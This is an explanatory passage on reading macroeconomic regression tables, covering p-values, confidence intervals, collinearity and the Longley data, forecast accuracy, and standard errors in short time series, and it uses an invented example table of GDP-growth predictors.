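# Judging predictors in short macroeconomic regressions: p-values, confidence intervals and forecast accuracy

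## What a regression table reports and what a forecaster needs to know

Economists who want to explain or forecast an aggregate such as GDP growth or inflation often start with a linear regression, an equation that expresses the outcome as a weighted sum of other variables, called regressors or predictors, plus an error. The usual method, least squares, chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors in the sample. The results appear in a table with one row per regressor. Because macroeconomic samples are short and regressors tend to move together, a small p-value in one of those rows is weak evidence that the variable belongs in a forecasting model, though many readers take it as a sign that it does.

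In this invented example, the outcome is GDP growth in the next quarter, in per cent at an annual rate, and the sample is 60 quarters. The regression also has a constant, which the table leaves out.

| Regressor | Coefficient | Standard error | t-statistic | p-value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth this quarter (%) | 0.18 | 0.13 | 1.38 | 0.17 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
| Term spread: long minus short government yields (points) | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.40 | −0.31 to 0.77 |
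| Credit spread: corporate minus government yields (points) | −0.84 | 0.40 | −2.10 | 0.04 | −1.64 to −0.04 |
| Consumer sentiment (standard deviations) | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.49 | −0.52 to 1.08 |

The R², the share of the variance of growth that the equation accounts for, is 0.31. The residuals, the gaps between actual and fitted growth, have a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. The credit spread and consumer sentiment have a correlation of −0.7 in the sample, so sentiment tends to be low when the spread is wide.

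### Reading the columns

The coefficient on the credit spread is −0.84, so a spread one point wider goes with growth 0.84 points lower in the next quarter, holding the other three regressors fixed. The standard error, 0.40, estimates the standard deviation of that coefficient across repeated samples of 60 quarters, and it is larger when the credit spread is correlated with the other regressors. Dividing the coefficient by the standard error gives the t-statistic, −2.10.

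The p-value is a conditional probability. The null hypothesis is that the population coefficient, the value that unlimited data from the same economy would reveal, is exactly zero. Suppose this is true and everything else in the calculation is right: the relation is linear, it held steady for fifteen years, and the standard error is correct. Then 4% of samples would give a t-statistic at least 2.10 away from zero in either direction. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), issued by the American Statistical Association (ASA), gives the same definition in general form and adds that a small p-value may cast doubt on the null hypothesis or on the underlying assumptions. In short time series, the assumptions are often more doubtful than the null hypothesis.

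The 95% confidence interval is the coefficient plus or minus about two standard errors, here −0.84 ± 2.00 × 0.40, or −1.64 to −0.04. If the assumptions hold, intervals built this way contain the population coefficient in 95% of samples, but any single interval either contains it or doesn't. The interval is also the set of values that a test at the 5% level would not reject. The review *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes a recent move to present intervals as measures of compatibility between the data and the full set of assumptions. Read this way, the data are compatible with a credit spread that matters a great deal (−1.64) and with one that hardly matters (−0.04).

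A joint F-test asks whether several coefficients are all zero at once. It compares the R² of the full regression with that of a smaller one that leaves out q of the regressors:

F = [(R²_full − R²_small) / q] / [(1 − R²_full) / (n − k)]

Here n is 60 and k, the number of estimated coefficients including the constant, is 5. The F-statistic for all four regressors together is (0.31/4)/(0.69/55) = 6.2, with a p-value below 0.001. Leaving out only the credit spread and sentiment lowers R² to 0.18, so the F-statistic for that pair is (0.13/2)/(0.69/55) = 5.2, with a p-value of 0.009. The evidence that the pair matters is therefore stronger than the evidence for either the credit spread (p = 0.04) or sentiment (p = 0.49) alone. A reader who keeps the credit spread and drops sentiment because of their separate p-values is assuming that their effects can be told apart, which is barely possible in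 this sample.

### Why 0.04 is not the probability of no effect

According to the second principle of the ASA statement, a p-value describes the data in relation to a hypothesis, not the hypothesis itself. A p-value of 0.04 therefore does not mean that there is a 4% chance that the credit spread has no effect.

Suppose 20 of 100 candidate predictors have a real effect, and a test has 30% power, meaning that it detects a real effect 30% of the time. It finds 6 of the 20. Of the 80 with no effect, 5%, or 4, come out significant by chance. So 4 of the 10 significant predictors have no real effect, although each has a p-value below 0.05. That share depends on the test's power and on how many candidates have a real effect, and the p-value measures neither.

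Estimates for published economics vary widely for this reason. Lang (2025), in *How Credible Is the Credibility Revolution?*, modelled the distribution of t-statistics in leading journals. In the preferred model, 65% of narrowly rejected null hypotheses are likely to be false rejections. According to Lang's 2023 working paper, the t-statistic would have to reach 5.48 for the null to have only a 5% chance of being true. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, find a much lower figure for experimental economics, where a result with p = 0.05 has a 16% chance of reflecting a true effect close to zero, meaning smaller than about a third of its standard error. Part of the gap must come from the models, since Lang allows for effects of exactly zero and Vu and Faridani do not. Vu and Faridani's approach seems more natural for macroeconomic regressors,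 because hardly any two aggregates are wholly unrelated and the doubt is usually about the size of the effect.

Vu and Faridani mainly asked how often a just-significant result would be significant again, with the same sign, in a new sample of the same size. For p = 0.05 they put the chance at 0.25 in experimental economics, 0.34 for randomised trials and between 0.43 and 0.50 for quasi-experimental studies, which use observational data. Chances this low are unsurprising. Even if the true effect were exactly equal to the estimate, a repeat would land above or below the threshold about equally often, so the chance would be about one in two. It is lower still because just-significant estimates tend to be too large. None of these literatures consists of quarterly time series, but Vu and Faridani trace most of the differences between fields to sample size, so there is little reason to expect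 a higher chance with 60 quarters of data.

### Why 0.04 does not measure size or usefulness

The invented table illustrates the tendency to overstate. With a standard error of 0.40, a credit-spread coefficient must exceed 0.80 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. If the true value is −0.40, every significant estimate with the right sign is at least double the true value.

The ASA's fifth principle is that significance does not measure the size of an effect or its importance. A trivial effect will have a tiny p-value if the sample is large enough, while a large effect may not have a small p-value if the sample is short. The second case is more common in short macroeconomic samples. Consumer sentiment has a p-value of 0.49, but its confidence interval extends to 1.08, so the sample does not exclude an effect larger than the one estimated for the credit spread. Economists sometimes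 mistake a large p-value for evidence of no effect. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* re-examined 135 claims of no effect in 81 articles published in the top five economics journals between 2020 and 2023, and concluded that the standard procedures behind such claims probably miss real effects at unacceptable rates.

Statisticians have disagreed about what to do next. Matthews (2026) recounts that a 2019 editorial in the American Statistical Association's (ASA) journal called for an end to the phrase "statistically significant". In 2021, the *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* made clear that the editorial was not official policy and that p-values, properly used, remain important tools. The task force nonetheless agreed that significance is not necessarily a measure of practical importance. Matthews finds that the most widely cited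 remedy has been a stricter threshold, 0.005 in place of 0.05. That would reduce the number of chance findings, but the test would still concern a population coefficient rather than forecast accuracy.

Economists disagree about how badly their profession confuses statistical with economic significance. Ziliak and McCloskey (2004), in *Size Matters*, used 19 questions to assess every full-length paper in the *American Economic Review* that used regression and significance tests. By their count, 70% of 182 papers in the 1980s failed to distinguish the two kinds of significance, as did 82% of 137 papers in the 1990s. On the question closest to forecasting, the share of papers that avoided choosing variables solely by statistical significance fell from 68.1% to 25.5%. Hoover and Siegler (2008), in *Sound and fury*, found no convincing evidence of systematic confusion and accused the critics of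 inaccurate and tendentious readings of the papers. McCloskey and Ziliak (2008), in *Signifying nothing*, stood by their criticism. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution because they depend on how two readers interpreted the papers.

Soyer and Hogarth (2010), in *Econometrics and decision making*, showed academic economists a standard table for a regression with a single regressor X and an R² of 0.50. The 95% confidence interval for the slope ran from 0.936 to 1.067. They asked for the probability that someone with X = 1 would have an outcome above 0.936. The correct answer was 51%, because the scatter of individual outcomes was much larger than the uncertainty about the slope. Yet 60% of respondents put the probability above 80%. Answers hardly changed for another group whose regression had an R² of 0.25. Economists who saw only a scatter plot did much better, though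 they complained that they had too little information.

The 257 economists who took part were 9% of those invited, and nobody knows how the rest would have done. The study later appeared as *The illusion of predictability* (2012). Zhang, Heck and colleagues found the same confusion among experts in three preregistered experiments, reported in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*.

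The residual standard deviation in the invented table is 2.1. Even if all the coefficients were exactly right, growth would fall within about 4.2 points of the forecast 95% of the time, assuming normally distributed errors. For a forecast of 2% growth, that range runs from about −2.2% to 6.2%, which includes both a deep contraction and a boom. The significance column doesn't show this range, and Soyer and Hogarth found that fewer than a tenth of the regression studies they sampled from four leading journals reported the residual standard deviation.

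### Three questions about one row

Someone looking at the credit-spread row may want to know any of the following:

- Is the population coefficient different from zero, given the other regressors?
- Would adding the variable, with its coefficient estimated from this sample, make forecasts more accurate?
- Would changing the variable change the outcome?

The p-value bears only on whether the population coefficient is zero. A forecaster has only an estimate of that coefficient, so forecast accuracy also depends on the error in the estimate. Suppose the true value is −0.20. A forecaster who uses an estimate of −0.84 is off by 0.64 points of growth for every point by which the spread departs from its average, while one who ignores the spread is off by 0.20 (leaving aside the adjustments in the other coefficients). Including the spread therefore makes the forecasts worse, even though rejecting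 zero was correct. One can use a predictor's t-statistic to calculate roughly how strong it has to be before the gain from including it exceeds the loss from estimation error.

A regression table is even less informative about whether changing the variable would change the outcome. Credit spreads, for example, may widen because bond investors expect a recession. They could then be an excellent predictor of growth, even if a central bank that narrowed them by buying corporate bonds might not raise growth. *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research* (Dyer, 2025) makes similar distinctions in medicine. A researcher may ask whether a factor predicts a disease by itself or whether it adds anything to the predictors already in use. Whether doctors should intervene on the factor is a causal question and needs causal methods.

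### Measuring forecast accuracy in a short record

Every number in the table is in-sample, meaning it comes from the same 60 quarters that the researcher used to estimate the equation. In-sample fit makes a model look better than it is, because adding a regressor never worsens the fit of a least squares regression. Adding a column of random numbers would raise the R² of this regression by about 0.01 on average. An out-of-sample measure uses quarters that the researcher left out of the estimation.

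Ziliak and McCloskey retell how Milton Friedman, as a wartime statistician, learned that a regression can fit well and still predict badly. His regression of alloy strength on composition fitted very well and predicted that a new alloy would last about 200 hours under stress. The metallurgists made two, and one broke in about two hours and the other in about three. Friedman was extrapolating to an alloy that nobody had tried, which is a harsher test than most quarterly forecasts face, although a recession can be nearly as harsh.

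Forecasters also judge accuracy against a benchmark, a simpler forecast that a predictor must beat, such as the historical mean or an autoregression, which forecasts a variable from its own past values. The usual measure is the mean squared forecast error (MSFE), the average of the squared errors. If the benchmark's errors over three quarters are 1, −3 and 2 points, its MSFE is (1 + 9 + 4)/3 = 4.67. A second forecast with errors of 0, −3 and 1 has an MSFE of 3.33. Its relative MSFE is 3.33/4.67 = 0.71, and any value below 1 is an improvement on the benchmark. Three quarters are too few to establish that the second forecast is better, and the one large error accounts for most of both averages because the errors are squared.

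Macroeconomists cannot get more data by running the experiment again. Statistical offices publish GDP once a quarter, so fifteen years yield 60 observations, often covering only one recession. The quarterly national accounts of the United States go back to 1947, which gives a little over 300 quarters, with twelve recessions between 1948 and 2020. Using all of them means pooling periods of fixed and floating exchange rates, and the high inflation of the 1970s with years of near-zero interest rates. A longer sample shrinks the standard errors but makes it less likely that one set of coefficients fits the whole period. The shortage of data also makes out-of-sample testing harder, because holding back quarters for testing leaves fewer for estimation.

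The first checks below concern the printed standard errors and p-values. They cover how far correlation among the regressors has widened the intervals, whether the standard errors are reliable in a short time series, and how much searching for a specification preceded the table. The next checks concern forecasts, and cover the forecast gain that a t-statistic implies, forecast comparisons, and the later record of significant predictors. The remaining parts explain what to do when the regression table and the forecast evidence disagree, and how to forecast without selecting predictors by significance.

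## Measuring how far correlated regressors widen the intervals

In the invented table, the credit spread's standard error of 0.40 comes partly from having only 60 quarters of noisy data and partly from the spread's correlation with consumer sentiment. A reader can separate the two with the variance inflation factor (VIF), the factor by which correlation with the other regressors multiplies the variance of a coefficient estimate.

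### The variance of one coefficient

Suppose a regression has a constant and one regressor, x. If the errors are independent and all have variance σ², the estimated slope has variance σ²/(T·Var(x)), where T is the number of observations (the n of the F-statistic above). The estimate is more precise when the errors are less noisy, the sample is longer or x varies more.

The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem reduces a regression with many regressors to this simple case. Regressing one regressor, xⱼ, on all the others leaves residuals, which are the part of xⱼ that the others do not share. Regressing the outcome on those residuals alone then gives exactly the coefficient that xⱼ has in the full regression. "Holding the other regressors fixed" therefore means that any movement xⱼ shares with them contributes nothing to its coefficient.

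Let R²ⱼ be the R² from regressing xⱼ on the other regressors. The residuals then have variance Var(xⱼ)·(1 − R²ⱼ), and putting this in place of Var(x) gives

Var(bⱼ) = σ² / [T · Var(xⱼ) · (1 − R²ⱼ)]

Greene, in *Econometrics I*, derives the same expression with matrix algebra. The VIF is 1/(1 − R²ⱼ), which equals 1 when xⱼ is uncorrelated with the other regressors. The standard error grows with the square root of the VIF.

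The credit spread's correlation of −0.7 with sentiment alone makes R²ⱼ at least 0.49, so the VIF is at least 1.96 and the standard error is at least 1.4 times what it would be without any correlation. The standard error would then be 0.29 or less. The correlation matters in that table, but it is mild by macroeconomic standards.

### Two regressors with a correlation of 0.95

Suppose a forecaster has 40 quarters of data and two surveys of business confidence, both standardized to mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is 0.95, both true coefficients are 0.5, and the error variance is 1.

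Regressing one survey on the other gives an R² of 0.95² = 0.9025, which leaves 0.0975 of the variance unshared. The VIF is 1/0.0975 = 10.3. Each standard error is √(1/(40 × 0.0975)) = 0.51, compared with √(1/40) = 0.16 if the surveys were uncorrelated. The true t-ratio, the population coefficient divided by this standard error, is 0.5/0.51, or about 1. Each coefficient is therefore significant at the 5% level in about one sample in six, and in roughly two samples out of three neither coefficient is significant.

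The sum of the two coefficients behaves quite differently. With correlation ρ, the variances of the sum and the difference are

Var(b₁ + b₂) = (σ²/T) · 2/(1 + ρ) = 0.026

Var(b₁ − b₂) = (σ²/T) · 2/(1 − ρ) = 1.0

The sum of the coefficients therefore has a standard error of 0.16 and, since its true value is 1, a true t-ratio of 6.2. The difference between the coefficients has a standard error of 1.0. The two surveys move together throughout the sample, and when both rise by one point, growth rises by the sum of the coefficients. The difference can be estimated only from the gap between the surveys, which has a standard deviation of just 0.32.

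The same calculation for other correlations, with everything else unchanged, gives:

| Correlation | VIF | Standard error of each coefficient | Chance that a given coefficient is significant | Standard error of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 87% | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.18 | 76% | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.22 | 59% | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.36 | 27% | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 0.51 | 16% | 0.16 |
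| 0.99 | 50.3 | 1.12 | 7% | 0.16 |

For example, in a sample where the two estimated coefficients are 0.85 and 0.13 and the estimated error variance is 1, the t-statistics are 1.7 and 0.3. The 95% intervals run from −0.18 to 1.88 and from −0.90 to 1.16, so both include zero. Yet the F-statistic for the test that both coefficients are zero is 19, with a p-value far below 0.001.

These results are consistent because each t-test lets the other coefficient adjust. The data are compatible with a zero coefficient on the first survey if the coefficient on the second is about 0.94, and equally compatible with a zero coefficient on the second if the coefficient on the first rises to compensate. They are not compatible with both coefficients being zero. Neither survey is significant on its own because the data don't settle how the effect divides between them, even though their total effect is large.

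Estimated signs flip for the same reason. The errors in the two estimates have a correlation of −0.95, so a sample that overstates one coefficient almost always understates the other. Each estimate is negative in about 16% of samples, and the two are rarely both negative, so about a third of samples give one survey the wrong sign. Those negative coefficients are almost never significant. A small negative coefficient on a confidence survey, with a t-statistic of −0.4, therefore doesn't need a theory to explain it.

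The same pattern appears in real data, such as Greene's 52 observations on US gasoline. A regression of log consumption on log income and the log gasoline price gives a price coefficient of −0.17 (t = −4.4). Adding the prices of new cars, used cars and public transport shrinks the gasoline price coefficient to −0.03 (t = −0.6) and doubles the standard error on income. None of the three added prices has a t-statistic above 1.6 in absolute value, but the F-statistic for the three together, calculated from the residual sums of squares that Greene reports, is 9.3 (p < 0.001). Dropping every variable with a p-value above 0.05 would remove all four prices from the demand equation.

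### The Longley data

The best-known collinear data set in economics is a short macroeconomic sample, with 16 annual observations for the United States from 1947 to 1962. The outcome is employment, and the six regressors include the calendar year. James Longley published the data in 1967 to test whether regression programs computed correctly, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still distributes them with certified answers. The coefficients and standard errors below come from NIST's *Longley.dat*, converted to thousands of jobs per unit shown. The p-values and VIFs come from Sallan (2025), *Examining the longley Dataset*.

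| Regressor | Coefficient | Standard error | p-value | VIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNP deflator (index points) | 15.1 | 84.9 | 0.86 | 136 |
| GNP ($ billion) | −35.8 | 33.5 | 0.31 | 1,789 |
| Unemployed (thousands) | −2.02 | 0.49 | 0.003 | 34 |
| Armed forces (thousands) | −1.03 | 0.21 | <0.001 | 3.6 |
| Population (thousands) | −0.05 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 399 |
| Year | 1,829 | 455 | 0.003 | 759 |

The R² is 0.995 and the F-statistic for all six regressors is 330, but an extra $1 billion of gross national product (GNP) goes with 36,000 fewer jobs, other things fixed. When Sallan regresses employment on GNP alone, the same $1 billion goes with 35,000 more jobs, and the t-statistic is 20. The coefficient on the year is also strange, because it adds 1.8 million jobs annually although employment grew by about 0.7 million a year. The negative coefficients on GNP and population offset the excess.

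By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, the GNP coefficient is estimated only from the part of GNP that the other five regressors do not explain. A VIF of 1,789 means that they explain 99.94% of its variance. GNP rose from $234 billion to $555 billion over these years, but the unexplained part has a standard deviation of only about $2.3 billion. A later version of the data set, which Sallan also prints, contains revised GNP figures, some of which differ from Longley's by $2–3 billion. These revisions are about as large as the variation that determines the coefficient.

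Beaton, Rubin and Barone (1972), in *The Acceptability of Regression Solutions*, argued that even the numerically accurate solution is probably an unreasonable estimate for these data. They thought errors in the data and the choice of model may affect the answer more than the method of computation does. This seems right, and it applies well beyond Longley's 16 years because statistical offices revise most national accounts.

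The estimates also move a great deal when someone changes the list of regressors or the sample. Roy and Pankov, in *Multicollinearity in the Longley Data*, set out an exercise from Greene's textbook that keeps only the year, the deflator, GNP and the armed forces, and then leaves out 1962. Run on NIST's figures, it gives these coefficients on GNP, next to those already quoted:

| Regressors | Years | Thousand jobs per $ billion of GNP |
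|---|---|---|
| All six | 1947–62 | −36 |
| Year, deflator, GNP, armed forces | 1947–62 | +64 |
| Year, deflator, GNP, armed forces | 1947–61 | +91 |
| GNP alone | 1947–62 | +35 |

Leaving out that year also changes the coefficient on the deflator from −20 to −181. The standard error of the original estimate was about 139, so the change is only slightly more than one standard error. The −20 was already too imprecise to rely on.

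Joint tests help here too, though less simply than with the two surveys. The deflator, GNP and population are each insignificant, and the F-statistic for the three together is only 1.7 (p = 0.23), because the year is still in the regression and already captures the common trend. If the year goes as well, the F-statistic for the four is about 216. The sample leaves little doubt that employment rose along with these trending series, and it contains almost nothing about which of them deserves the credit. (All these tests take the printed standard errors at face value, which is risky with trending data.)

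### Collinearity as a shortage of data

Arthur Goldberger, an econometrician at the University of Wisconsin, thought that textbooks made far too much of collinearity. In an interview that Bet On It's *Goldberger Explains Why My Referee Was Wrong* quotes, he said that "the terrible thing that happens is you get large standard errors". His 1991 textbook includes a parody chapter, which Giles (2011) reprints, on "micronumerosity", meaning a small sample. The parody recommends counting the observations as a test for the problem, and it lists the same symptoms as the usual chapter on collinearity: imprecise estimates, hypotheses accepted only because the data are weak, and results that shift when a few observations are added.

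The variance formula supports this argument. Hansen notes in *Econometrics* that with two standardized regressors the variance is σ²/[T(1 − ρ²)], so a high correlation raises it in the same way as a small sample. In the survey example, T(1 − ρ²) is 40 × 0.0975 = 3.9, so for estimating one coefficient, the 40 quarters carry about as much information as four quarters of uncorrelated data. Getting the standard error back down to 0.16 would take 410 quarters, or just over a century. Hansen adds that large standard errors reflect this imprecision, so collinearity widens the intervals without distorting inference.

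Collinearity is therefore no objection to a result that is precise anyway. Goldberger is surely right on this point, because standard errors, if correct, already include the effect of the correlation, and a critic who marks the result down again is counting it twice. The economist who writes Bet On It complains of a referee who spent over a page on the correlation between two regressors in a paper whose standard errors were quite small.

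The analogy with a small sample is incomplete, because some observations help much more than others. Suppose that in the 41st quarter one survey stands at +1 and the other at −1, a gap more than six times the usual size. That quarter carries about as much information about the difference between the coefficients as the previous 40 put together, and cuts the standard error of the difference from 1.0 to about 0.7. Another ordinary quarter would barely change it. To tell two indicators apart, it therefore helps to look for episodes, or other countries, in which they moved separately. But an estimate that relies on one such quarter also depends heavily on whatever else happened in it.

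### Cut-offs and dropped regressors

Many textbooks treat a VIF above 10 as a sign of trouble, and some use 5. Neither cutoff follows from the formula. The VIF is only one of the quantities that determine a standard error, and a long sample or a small error variance can offset a large VIF. With 4,000 observations instead of 40, the two surveys would still have a VIF of 10.3, but each standard error would be 0.05 and each true t-ratio about 10. In the Longley regression, the VIF is 34 for the number of unemployed and 759 for the year, yet both have p-values of 0.003.

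Greene reproduces a request for help from a researcher with 24,025 observations and two predictors with a correlation of 0.96. The predictors' VIFs were about 12, both coefficients were significant, and the researcher asked whether the correlation was a problem. It was not a problem for the precision of those two coefficients.

A low VIF is not very reassuring either, because it depends on how the model is written, a problem Smith raises in *The Trouble with Multicollinearity Measures*. The forecaster could replace the two surveys with their average and half the gap between them. These are uncorrelated, so both VIFs fall to 1. The fitted values and forecasts do not change, and the coefficient on the half-gap, which equals the difference between the original coefficients, still has a standard error of 1.0. It is now imprecise because the half-gap hardly varies. Economists make a similar switch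 when they replace a short and a long interest rate with the short rate and the term spread. The width of the interval is what matters, and the VIF is useful for explaining why it is wide.

Forecasters usually respond to a high VIF by dropping one of the regressors, which makes the table look much better but changes what the remaining coefficient estimates. Dropping the second survey cuts the standard error on the first from 0.51 to 0.16. The first survey's coefficient now includes the effect of the part of the second survey that the first can predict, so its expected value is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.975. A typical 95% interval would run from 0.65 to 1.30 and exclude the true value of 0.5. The t-statistic of about 6 is a correct test of whether growth moves with the first survey, but it is badly misleading about whether that survey matters given the other one.

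Dropping a regressor may still be reasonable. Greene suggests comparing the two options by mean squared error, the variance of the estimate plus its squared bias. Keeping both surveys gives 0.256 for the first coefficient. Dropping the second gives 0.026 + 0.475² = 0.251, practically a tie. If the second survey's true coefficient were 1, the squared bias alone would be 0.90 and dropping it would be a bad mistake. The choice therefore depends on the size of a coefficient that the sample measures poorly, and a VIF contains no information about it. (The cost to forecasts of dropping one of the surveys is a separate calculation, and ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients instead of deleting them, is often a better compromise.)

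### When forecasts survive collinearity

A forecast uses all the coefficients together, so offsetting errors in them do little harm when the regressors move in the same direction. In the sample with estimates of 0.85 and 0.13, both coefficients are far from their true value of 0.5. If both surveys stand at +1, their combined contribution to the forecast is 0.98, against a true value of 1.00. If the first stands at +1 and the second at −1, the contribution is 0.72, against a true value of zero.

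For the two surveys, the variance that estimation error in the slopes adds to a forecast is

[(x₁ + x₂)/2]² · Var(b₁ + b₂) + [(x₁ − x₂)/2]² · Var(b₁ − b₂)

When both surveys are at +1, uncertainty about the coefficients adds 0.026 to the variance of the forecast error, which is negligible next to the error variance of 1. When one survey is at +1 and the other is at −1, it adds 1.0, which roughly doubles the variance of the forecast error.

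If the surveys keep the same variances and correlation of 0.95 as in the sample, the added variance averages 0.05, the same as for two uncorrelated surveys. Collinearity doesn't make the forecasts less accurate on average, because the surveys rarely take the combinations of values for which the poorly estimated difference between their coefficients would matter. If the correlation falls to zero after the sample ends and everything else stays the same, the average added variance rises to 0.51, an increase by a factor of 10.3, which is the VIF.

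Collinearity therefore does little harm to forecasts as long as the regressors keep the relation to each other that they had in the sample. In macroeconomics that relation tends to break down at inconvenient times. In the spring of 2020, US employment collapsed while government transfers raised household income. A model estimated on data in which the two had moved closely together provided little evidence on which coefficient to trust.

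In the Longley regression, GNP, population and the calendar year mostly rose together, so the equation fit well despite its odd coefficients. If GNP fell by $20 billion and nothing else changed, the equation would predict about 700,000 more jobs. In a real recession, unemployment would also rise and lower the prediction, but how closely the two effects offset each other would depend on coefficients that 16 observations barely determine.

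A forecaster can check for this before publishing a forecast by comparing the current gap between two collinear regressors with its past range. With more than two regressors, regression software can compute the standard error of the forecast at the current values. This standard error is larger when the combination of values is unusual, even if each value is ordinary by itself. The calculation assumes that the coefficients have not changed, so the standard error will be too small if the regressors' relation with the outcome has also changed.

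## Checking whether the standard errors hold in a short time series

Collinearity widens confidence intervals without making them wrong. In a short time series, however, the reported standard error is often too small, and sometimes the estimate is biased. Neither problem is visible from the interval itself, so a reader has to check for the conditions that cause them.

### Persistent errors and overlapping outcomes

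The variance formula for a coefficient treats the errors of different quarters as independent. Suppose instead that growth falls short of the forecast for three quarters in a row for the same reason, and that the credit spread is wide in all three. The formula then counts one coincidence as three. The ordinary standard error is too small when the errors and the regressor are both positively autocorrelated, meaning that high values tend to follow high values. If their autocorrelations at one quarter are r_u and r_x, and both die away geometrically, the true variance is larger than the printed one by the factor

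(1 + r_x·r_u) / (1 − r_x·r_u)

With r_x = 0.8 and r_u = 0.5, the factor is 2.33, so the standard error should be √2.33 ≈ 1.53 times as large. A reported t-statistic of 2.1 should then be about 1.4.

Autocorrelation in the residuals is a sign that the standard errors may be unreliable. In 60 quarters, a first-order autocorrelation (r) above about 0.26 would be unusual if the errors were independent. Many tables print the Durbin–Watson statistic instead, which is roughly 2(1 − r), so a value of 1.5 means a residual autocorrelation of about 0.25. The check is less sensitive when the regressors include lagged growth, because the lag absorbs some of the autocorrelation.

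Forecasters also create autocorrelation when their forecast periods overlap. If someone forecasts growth over the next four quarters and records a new observation every quarter, each outcome shares three of its four quarters with the next, so a single bad quarter affects four errors. The table shows how this overlap affects a test that ignores it, assuming that quarterly growth itself has independent errors.

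| Quarters in the outcome | Autocorrelation of the regressor | True standard error ÷ printed one | Rejections of a true null at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 1.0 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 17% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 30% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 22% |
| 8 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 43% |

The usual correction is a heteroskedasticity- and autocorrelation-consistent (HAC) standard error, most often Newey and West's (1987) version. The method multiplies each quarter's residual by the regressor and measures how these products covary with those up to L quarters earlier. It then adds the covariances to their variance, with smaller weights for longer gaps.

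HAC standard errors are right in very long samples but too small in short ones. They put declining weights on covariances at longer lags, which leaves out part of the covariance. With four-quarter outcomes and a regressor autocorrelation of 0.9, the standard error is 16% too small with three lags and 9% too small with six, even if every covariance is measured perfectly. In practice the covariances are estimated from residuals, which least squares makes smaller than the true errors. HAC standard errors also vary a good deal from sample to sample, and the usual cutoff of 1.96 doesn't account for that.

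Clark and McCracken (2009), in *In-Sample Tests of Predictive Ability*, measured the combined effect. They simulated 240 to 600 months of data that resembled US stock returns and their usual predictors, but gave the predictors no effect. They then applied a Wald test, which for a single coefficient is the square of the t-statistic, at the 10% level. For one-month returns, the test rejected the true null in close to 10% of samples. For 12-month returns, using Newey–West errors with 18 lags, it rejected the true null in 18.0% to 37.4% of samples.

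Those samples contain 20 to 50 separate years. Fifteen years of quarterly data contain only 15 separate four-quarter outcomes, so there is little reason to expect HAC errors to do better there.

### Trending variables and spurious regression

A random walk is a series in which each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable shock. In a regression of one random walk on an unrelated one, the slope is significant at the 5% level in about two-thirds of samples of 50 observations and about 85% of samples of 250. Granger and Newbold described this problem in 1974, and economists call it spurious regression.

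This is an extreme case of the problem with autocorrelated errors. Because the true slope is zero, the error is the outcome itself, apart from a constant. The outcome is a random walk, so its shocks never die away. As both autocorrelations approach 1, the variance factor above grows without bound. HAC standard errors do not fix this, and a longer sample makes it worse. The false slope is as likely to be positive as negative, so a plausible sign is only weak evidence of a real relationship.

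An old rule of thumb is to suspect any regression whose R² is higher than its Durbin–Watson statistic. The usual fix is to use growth rates or changes instead of levels. The exception is when two trending series are cointegrated, meaning they keep a stable relationship over time, because their levels then contain real information about each other. In the Longley data, employment and GNP both trend upwards, so the t-statistic of 20 from regressing one on the other is unreliable.

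### Persistent regressors that react to the outcome

Spurious regression is not the main risk in the invented table, because the outcome, growth, does not trend. But spreads and sentiment change slowly and also react to news about growth. Together, these two features make the estimated coefficient too high or too low on average, which economists call Stambaugh bias after a 1999 paper by Robert Stambaugh.

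Least squares uses each regressor's deviation from its sample average, which includes later quarters. Suppose growth is unexpectedly strong this quarter and the credit spread narrows as a result. Because the spread is persistent, it stays narrow, which lowers its sample average. The earlier spread used to predict this quarter's growth is now wider relative to that average. This pairs a positive error with a positive deviation, which pushes the coefficient up.

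For a regression with one predictor, the bias is approximately

bias ≈ −(σ_uv/σ_v²) · (1 + 3φ)/T

Here φ is the regressor's autocorrelation, v is the surprise in the regressor, u is the error in the outcome, σ_uv is the covariance of u and v, and σ_v² is the variance of v. Suppose the credit spread has an autocorrelation of 0.9, its surprises have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the growth errors have a standard deviation of 2.1, and the correlation between the surprises and the errors is −0.5. The ratio σ_uv/σ_v² is then −3.5, and the bias in 60 quarters is 3.5 × 3.7/60 = 0.22. This is more than half the standard error, which is about 0.39 in this one-predictor regression.

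The bias has the opposite sign to the correlation between the surprises. For the credit spread the bias is positive, so if the true coefficient were −0.84, the estimate would average −0.62, and the table would make the evidence for the spread look weaker than it is. In the best-known case, which uses the ratio of dividends to prices to predict share returns, the bias makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A jump in share prices raises returns and lowers the ratio, so the bias is again positive, but here theory predicts a positive coefficient.

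Ibragimov, Kim and Skrobotov (2025), in *Robust Cauchy-Based Methods for Predictive Regressions*, point out that if a predictor of this kind is close to a random walk, the estimate does not follow a normal distribution even in very long samples. The warning sign is an autocorrelation near 1 combined with a clear correlation between the regression's residuals and the same quarter's surprise in the predictor. The surprise is the residual from regressing the predictor on its own previous value.

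### Many regressors that respond to past outcomes

Least squares mixes later quarters into earlier ones when it subtracts the average, and it does so in more complicated ways when there are several regressors. It fits each regressor to all the others over the whole sample and uses the remainder, which is the part the others do not explain. Each quarter's remainder therefore depends partly on values from neighbouring quarters. If this quarter's growth error affects next quarter's regressors, this quarter's remainder becomes correlated with this quarter's error.

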